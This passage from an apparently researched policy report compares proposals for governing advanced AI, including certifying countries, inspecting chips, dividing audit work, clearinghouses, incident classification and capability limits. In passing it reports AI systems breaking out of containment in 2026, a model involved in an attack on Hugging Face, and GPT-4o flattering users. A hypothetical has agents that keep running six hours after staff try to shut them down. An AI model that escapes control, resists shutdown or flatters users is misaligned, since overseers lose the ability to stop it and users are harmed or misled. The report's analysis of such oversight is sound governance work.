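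According to the Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026), the two chairs of the first Dialogue, in Geneva, acknowledged in their summary that opinion remains divided about what AI governance should cover, what should come first and which institutions it needs. The next Dialogue will be in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must also lead talks between governments on shared priorities, in time for a wider UN review of digital policy that September.

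The panel could still influence testing by judging which methods are supported by good evidence, and it can speak to countries outside the Network. It would have to rely on evidence that companies and national institutes choose to publish.

### Certifying countries, as in civil aviation

Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, propose a new organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. It would work in four steps:

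1. Governments agree on minimum standards for overseeing AI.
2. Each country writes the standards into its own law and enforces them on its own companies.
3. The international organisation checks whether the country's laws and enforcement meet the standards, and certifies the country if they do.
4. Certified countries refuse to import products that contain or depend on AI from uncertified ones. They can also stop selling them specialised AI chips.

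Civil aviation works in a similar way. The International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, sets standards and audits national aviation authorities, and those authorities license the airlines. The agency cannot ground an aircraft, so the pressure to comply comes from countries that control access to their airports. In May 2021, for example, the United States found that Mexico's aviation authority fell short of the international standards. Mexican airlines could keep their existing flights to the United States but could not add new ones until September 2023, when Mexico regained its rating.

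The arrangement suits governments that do not want foreign inspectors in their companies. An American developer would show its secrets only to American officials, and the international organisation would check those officials' work.

The proposal's main difficulty is that the United States and China could stay out. The threat of an import ban puts pressure on a country that depends on foreign buyers more than they depend on its products, but much of the world depends on American models and Chinese goods. Mexico had strong reasons to satisfy the United States, but few countries could put the United States under the same pressure. Customs officers would also struggle to tell whether a product depended on AI from an uncertified country.

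Supporters can reply that neither power would have to join at the start. If the EU, Japan, India and other large markets jointly required certification, American and Chinese companies would lose sales and might press their own governments to qualify. The EU's AI Act already makes access to a large market depend on compliance, and OpenAI and Anthropic have accepted that condition.

Deciding where to set the standard is harder. If certification required binding government oversight of models during development, neither the UK nor the US federal government would currently qualify. A standard low enough for both would change little. The standard could start low and grow stricter, as aviation standards did over decades, but aviation had the advantage that every country could see when an aircraft had crashed.

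### Inspecting computing power, as in nuclear safeguards

Under other proposals, international inspectors would visit the places where companies train AI. These proposals follow the example of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), founded in 1957. Most countries without nuclear weapons have promised not to build them and must declare their nuclear material to the agency. Inspectors check the declarations with measurements, seals, cameras and visits. The agency can report a violation to the UN Security Council but cannot punish it.

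An AI agency would count specialised chips instead of uranium, because training a frontier model takes a huge number of them. *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) describes how this might work. Each chip would occasionally save a trace of the model it was training. The developer would keep a record of the whole training run, and inspectors would check whether the traces on a sample of chips matched that record. Governments would also track chips from the factory, so that nobody could stockpile them secretly.

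Inspectors could check a random sample of chips rather than every one. If 1% of a country's registered chips held traces of an undeclared training run, a sample of 299 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them, even if the country had millions of chips. Sampling from the register would not detect unregistered chips. The IAEA faced a similar problem in Iraq, where a secret weapons programme was discovered only after the 1991 war. In 1997 it introduced an additional agreement that gives inspectors wider access, including to undeclared sites, in countries that accept it.

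Inspectors can also learn less about danger from chips than from uranium. They could confirm the size of a training run without learning whether the model was safe. Once someone has published a model's weights, anyone can copy them. OpenAI's break-in of July 2026 came from running many agents behind weak barriers, which a check on training size would have missed. Supporters can answer that inspectors would at least know which large models exist, including those a company never plans to release. Governments could then demand tests of those models and evidence that they are contained.

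The political objection is more serious. Nuclear inspections fall mainly on countries without nuclear weapons, while the five powers that the 1968 treaty recognises as nuclear-weapon states accept only limited, voluntary ones. An AI agency would have to inspect the leading powers themselves, and the United States and China would suspect its inspectors of spying.

Rival powers have accepted inspections before. Under the New START treaty of 2010, the United States and Russia could each make up to 18 visits a year to the other's nuclear forces, under rules that protected unrelated secrets. The visits stopped during the pandemic in 2020 and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

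## Proposals for dividing and coordinating the work

No international body can order an AI test, so each government has to decide which checks to carry out itself, which to leave to private firms, and how to share the results. Governments have already made similar decisions about checks on aircraft, company accounts and nuclear plants.

### Who audits in other industries

*Public vs Private Bodies* (Stein, Gandhi and colleagues, 2024) compares nine auditing systems. Eight are American and cover aircraft, medical software, radio devices, company accounts, financial securities, and cybersecurity at nuclear plants, power grids and defence contractors. The ninth is the EU's oversight of large online platforms.

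Researchers divided each audit into three jobs: developing the method, collecting the evidence and judging it. Public bodies tended to do more of this work when an audit was "critical", meaning that the possible harm to outsiders was severe, the risks were uncertain, the company's claims were expensive to check, and the evidence was sensitive. Government staff are therefore heavily involved in aviation audits. Private firms check most radio devices because the devices are so numerous and can do relatively little harm.

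Stein and colleagues turned this pattern into a three-step procedure:

1. Decide how critical the audit is. If it is critical, a public body or an auditor appointed by one should carry it out.
2. Work out who has the staff, skills and access, or could build them efficiently. Private firms have the advantage when there are many audits and little sensitive information.
3. Choose the type of auditor that fits both answers.

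For advanced AI, the procedure gives this division:

| Audit | Suggested auditor | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for critical dangers that need access to a model's internals | Public body, or experts it appoints | Severe possible harm and sensitive evidence |
| Standard benchmarks, using ordinary queries | Private firms under public oversight | Cheap, standardised and less sensitive |
| Company governance, such as risk management and records | Private firms under public oversight | Similar audits exist in other industries |
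| Security against intruders | Private firms under public oversight, with exceptions | Methods are mature, but some findings would help attackers |

The public bodies would need hundreds of staff in a jurisdiction as large as the United States or the EU. Stein and colleagues estimated this by counting the staff who do such work in other industries and scaling the numbers to a US generative AI industry worth $25 billion in 2024. This gave 600 to 900 staff based on the 1,800 in aviation, 100 to 200 based on the 1,200 in medical devices, and 1,250 to 2,000 based on the 40 in nuclear cybersecurity.

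That range is too wide for planning a budget, and Stein and colleagues acknowledge that industry size may not match the demand for audits. If revenue quadrupled while the number of developers stayed the same, the method would produce an estimate of four times as many auditors. Counting tasks is more informative. Stein and colleagues assume up to a dozen auditors for a single threat, so six developers with four threats each would need up to 288 people if each threat at each developer had its own team. This rough figure also supports an estimate in the hundreds.

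The study shows who audits, but not how well they do it. Aviation ranks high for public involvement, yet the US aviation authority let Boeing's own employees do much of the checking of the 737 MAX. One of the aircraft crashed in 2018 and another in 2019, killing 346 people in total.

### How the advice has held up

Stein and colleagues treat public bodies as the most independent auditors, but the American testing centre is now a poor example because its reports are unpublished and it reportedly has informal ties to the White House. It is also small. If each employee cost $250,000 a year, its $10 million budget would pay for 40 people, far short of hundreds.

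METR, a private nonprofit that no government appointed, examined some of Anthropic's most sensitive internal evidence. The study's procedure would probably have given that work to a public body. METR found weaknesses in Anthropic's claims, but Anthropic could still cancel one of the planned checks. A government institute that depends on voluntary access has the same problem. A legal right to see the evidence, like the one Illinois will give auditors in 2028, may therefore matter more than whether the auditor is public or private.

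The study's category of security audits also needs revising. It covers protection against people breaking into a developer's systems, but not against models breaking out, as happened in 2026. An auditor can check a password policy from documents, but has to trigger an alarm and time the response to learn whether a shutdown works. Such a test is intrusive and its results are sensitive, so under the study's first step, a public body or its appointees should run it. The British institute's incident in July 2026 shows that the public tester would also need an outside check.

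### Bank model validation

Banks have long combined internal and external checks on the statistical models they use to decide who gets a loan and to estimate future losses. In April 2011, US supervisors issued guidance, SR 11-7, which called for "effective challenge" of these models. This meant critical review by people who understood a model, had good reasons to be objective about it, and had enough influence to get it changed. Government examiners then inspected the bank, including how it reviewed its models.

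Suppose a model predicts that 200 of a bank's 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 do. If borrowers defaulted independently, more than about 250 defaults would almost never occur by chance, so the reviewers would have good grounds to demand a new model.

OpenAI's 2025 update of GPT-4o lacked one part of this arrangement. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone understood the model well enough to notice the flattery but had too little influence to stop the release. No outside examiner could ask why the company had overruled the team. Internal review can also fail. In 2012, the year after the guidance appeared, JPMorgan Chase lost more than $6 billion on trades after its own reviewers had approved a flawed risk model.

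On 17 April 2026, the supervisors replaced SR 11-7 with a looser version, SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) is meant mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to Management Solutions' *Revised Guide on Model Risk Management*, the new guidance is more flexible about how separate reviewers must be from a model's builders, but calls for more oversight of models bought from suppliers. The attached text, the Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, states that supervisors will not criticise a bank for failing to follow it.

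The new guidance does not cover generative AI or AI agents because, according to supervisors quoted in American Banker's *Regulators guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, such models are "novel and rapidly evolving". Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach* notes that the guidance still covers other AI models. It could therefore apply to the model that scores a loan application but not to the AI agent that discusses the loan with the applicant.

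The exclusion has a practical justification. A bank can compare a predicted default rate with actual defaults, but a chatbot's conversations have no single outcome to compare. Independent review would still be useful, and rapid change makes it more so. CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) reported in July that the agencies planned to ask for information on generative AI and agents.

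### A clearinghouse for evaluators

The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House in September 2026 calls for outside auditors, but does not define who qualifies or set rules for handling conflicts of interest. Desai (2026), whose company sells AI audits and could gain from stricter rules, warns in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with audits of very different quality. For example, one might hire the firm that helped design its safeguards, or leave the main risks out of the audit.

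The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from developers that opted in, and assign an auditor to each job. As a result, developers would neither choose their auditor nor pay it directly.

An experiment on pollution audits in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, supports this part of the proposal. Factories there normally chose and paid their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figures were higher. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors reported more truthfully, and the factories polluted less.

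A clearinghouse for AI could also assign evaluators and pay them centrally. Repeating their measurements would be harder than having a second inspector measure the same chimney, because two competent evaluators can disagree about what a model's test results mean. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that it is still very difficult to design AI evaluations that reliably measure what they are supposed to.

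Even evaluators that take no fee can have a financial conflict of interest. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that METR used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face attack. METR's tools came from the company it was investigating, and the model it used was from the same family as one that took part in the attack. Fees paid through a clearinghouse could cover such costs, though an evaluator might still need the developer's models.

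Developers would choose whether to join the clearinghouse, so a developer that expects a bad result could stay out, and the clearinghouse might be lenient with its members to keep their fees. The government would also oversee the clearinghouse directly, so a president who could influence a federal agency might be able to influence the clearinghouse too. That would undermine one of the federation's reasons for wanting a clearinghouse, which is that recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies.

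Other proposals differ on who should hold the money and choose the auditor:

- Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would give the money to an independent nonprofit, partly to ease competition-law concerns about rivals pooling their resources.
- Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* describes a market in which the government sets the standards and licensed private organisations check whether AI systems meet them. Companies would join voluntarily, in return for a trusted label and more legal certainty.
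- California's SB 813 requires the state to certify independent verification organisations by January 2028.

If developers can choose among competing verifiers, the lenient ones may win the most business. The legal benefits could make this worse by giving a company protection in return for a weak check. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Getting Third-Party AI Assessment Right* (2026) warns that a badly designed system could protect AI companies more than the public. Assigning verifiers to developers and checking a sample of the verifiers' work would each reduce the problem.

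### Common categories for incidents

Even honest reports are hard to compare if each authority counts something different. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) explain in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that an incident count may rise because people are reporting more incidents, more people are using AI, or each use has become more dangerous.

Their method starts with a precise question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then estimates both total harm and total exposure, and divides one by the other. The result falls into one of four main categories:

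| Category | Exposure | Harm per exposure | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Rising or flat | Rising | Urgent investigation, possibly new rules |
| Mitigating | Rising | Falling or flat | Keep monitoring |
| Concentrating | Falling | Rising or flat | Protect the groups still at risk |
| Receding | Falling or flat | Falling | Continue the current approach |

Suppose a chatbot's harmful incidents rise from 40 to 60 a year while its users double from 10 million to 20 million. The rate falls from 4 to 3 per million users, so the trend is "mitigating" even though there are more incidents. But if each of the four numbers could be off by a factor of two in either direction, and the errors were independent, the chance that the rate had fallen would be only about two in three. The method allows a fifth answer, "unclassifiable", for such cases.

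A test on chatbots and self-harm shows how much incident counts depend on their sources. Mengesha and colleagues searched a public incident database for conversations in which an AI system encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They counted two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Three of the twelve entries for 2025 combined many cases, and one of these drew on figures that OpenAI had published. Much of the apparent rise may therefore come from OpenAI disclosing more.

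Because these categories describe trends, they would not help a company choose which form to complete after a failure, but they do show what information the forms should require. If every report gave the model version, the type of harm and the number of people exposed, authorities could combine their figures. Current EU reports go to different authorities, and no one is required to combine or publish them.

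### Limits agreed among developers

Another proposal would coordinate the developers. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argued for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show they had adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

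OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives probability *pᵢ* to the *i*th word that actually appears in a text of *N* words, its perplexity is exp(−(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ*). A perplexity of 8 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between eight equally likely words. Lower is better. (In practice, models predict fragments of words.)

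This measure tracks a model's strength more closely than computing power does, because developers keep finding ways to train better models with the same amount of it. A METR employee quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) called it a much better guide than computing power alone for this reason. The state laws on frontier AI still use a computing power threshold.

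Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to work on shared measures, but objected to basing a limit on perplexity because it does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning after its initial training on text. Developers could therefore respect the limit while making their models more capable through reinforcement learning, and the limit would encourage them to do so.

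The available data lend some support to this objection. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimates that the abilities of open-weight models with the same perplexity have improved 52% as fast as those of the best open-weight models overall (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If this were also true of the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity would stretch one year's progress over about two years at most. Ivanov is unsure that it would be, especially if a cap pushed developers to put more effort into other methods.

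OpenAI's proposal also leaves the hardest parts open. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that it does not set the first limit, name anyone to check compliance or give a penalty for breaking the rules. Developers could start by letting an outside evaluator test every model on the same texts, kept secret so that nobody could train on them. These tests would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, which depended on lowered safeguards and weak isolation as well as the model's ability.

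### One failure in California, New York and Germany

In a hypothetical case, a large American developer offers a personal assistant built on its own frontier model. On Monday 1 March 2027, an update makes the assistant's agents send patients the wrong doses of their medicines. The agents continue for six hours after staff try to shut them down. Three users in California, two in New York and four in Germany end up in hospital. The developer identifies the cause the same day.

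The agents were out of the developer's control and people were injured, so the failure probably counts as a critical safety incident in both states. If the developer has signed the EU's Code of Practice, it would have these duties:

| Authority | Report | Latest date | Power to halt the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| California Office of Emergency Services | Critical safety incident | 16 March | None under SB 53 |
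| New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services | Critical safety incident | 4 March | None under the RAISE Act |
| EU AI Office | Serious incident | 16 March | The European Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall the model in the EU |
| German market surveillance authority | The same EU report, where appropriate | No separate date | Can ask the AI Office to act |

If patients were still in imminent danger, both state deadlines would move up to 2 March. If one of the German patients died on 1 March, a report would be due to the AI Office by 11 March. Illinois would probably also require a report within 72 hours, although nobody there was hurt, because its law requires developers to report harm wherever it occurs.

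All these reports would describe the same event, but New York's would be due first, when the developer knew least. Suppose the developer initially blamed the update, then found by 16 March that the main fault was in its shutdown system. California and the AI Office would receive the correct explanation, but New York might still have the wrong one unless the developer sent a correction. A single form with a shared case number would reduce the paperwork and let every authority see each revision.

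The states' reporting duties depend on how the model failed. If the assistant had given the nine patients bad advice but stopped when told to, neither state would have required a report. The developer might still have had to tell the AI Office about serious harm to health, but California could have learned of the injuries to three of its residents from the news.

Secrecy rules would limit what the authorities could tell each other. SB 53, for example, does not clearly allow California to share its report with New York or the EU. A more serious conflict could arise if the failure revealed a security flaw. American officials might ask the company to keep the details secret until it had repaired the flaw, while the AI Office demanded them. The company would then have to choose between a request from its own government and a legal duty in Europe. Such a request is plausible, because in September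 2026 the White House asked two developers to withhold new models from the British institute.

Only the developer could stop the assistant everywhere within minutes. The European Commission could remove the model from the EU market, but Californians could keep using it if the developer refused to act. The two states would have to ask a court for an order under other laws. The US federal government has no general power to recall a model, though in June 2026 it used export controls to take two of Anthropic's models off the market.

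### One authority or several

A central authority would be the simplest solution. It could receive one report, see all nine injuries together and order one halt. Experts are scarce, and California, New York and Germany would not each need a team able to examine a frontier model. A company would know whose instructions to follow. Internationally, a system for certifying countries might at least hold national authorities to one minimum standard.

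The main argument for having several overseers is that any one of them can fail. After the Cruise crash, California's motor vehicle agency learned from another government agency that the car had dragged a pedestrian. A single authority might have missed this or come under political pressure to overlook it. Several overseers can also try different methods and discover which work.

If two authorities each have a 30% chance of missing a dangerous fault and investigate independently, the chance that both miss it is 9%. But if both only read a developer's report that leaves out the fault, the second authority adds almost nothing. Overlapping oversight is therefore most valuable when the authorities use different evidence, such as the developer's logs, hospital records and their own tests.

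If several authorities could each halt a system, they would also halt more safe ones by mistake. If each of four authorities wrongly halted 5% of the safe systems it reviewed, and their errors were independent, a safe system reviewed by all four would have a 19% chance of being halted by at least one. That could cause serious problems for people who rely on the system, such as hospital staff who use it to sort emergency patients. One compromise would let any of the authorities order a pause of a few days, but require a joint decision or a court order to extend it.
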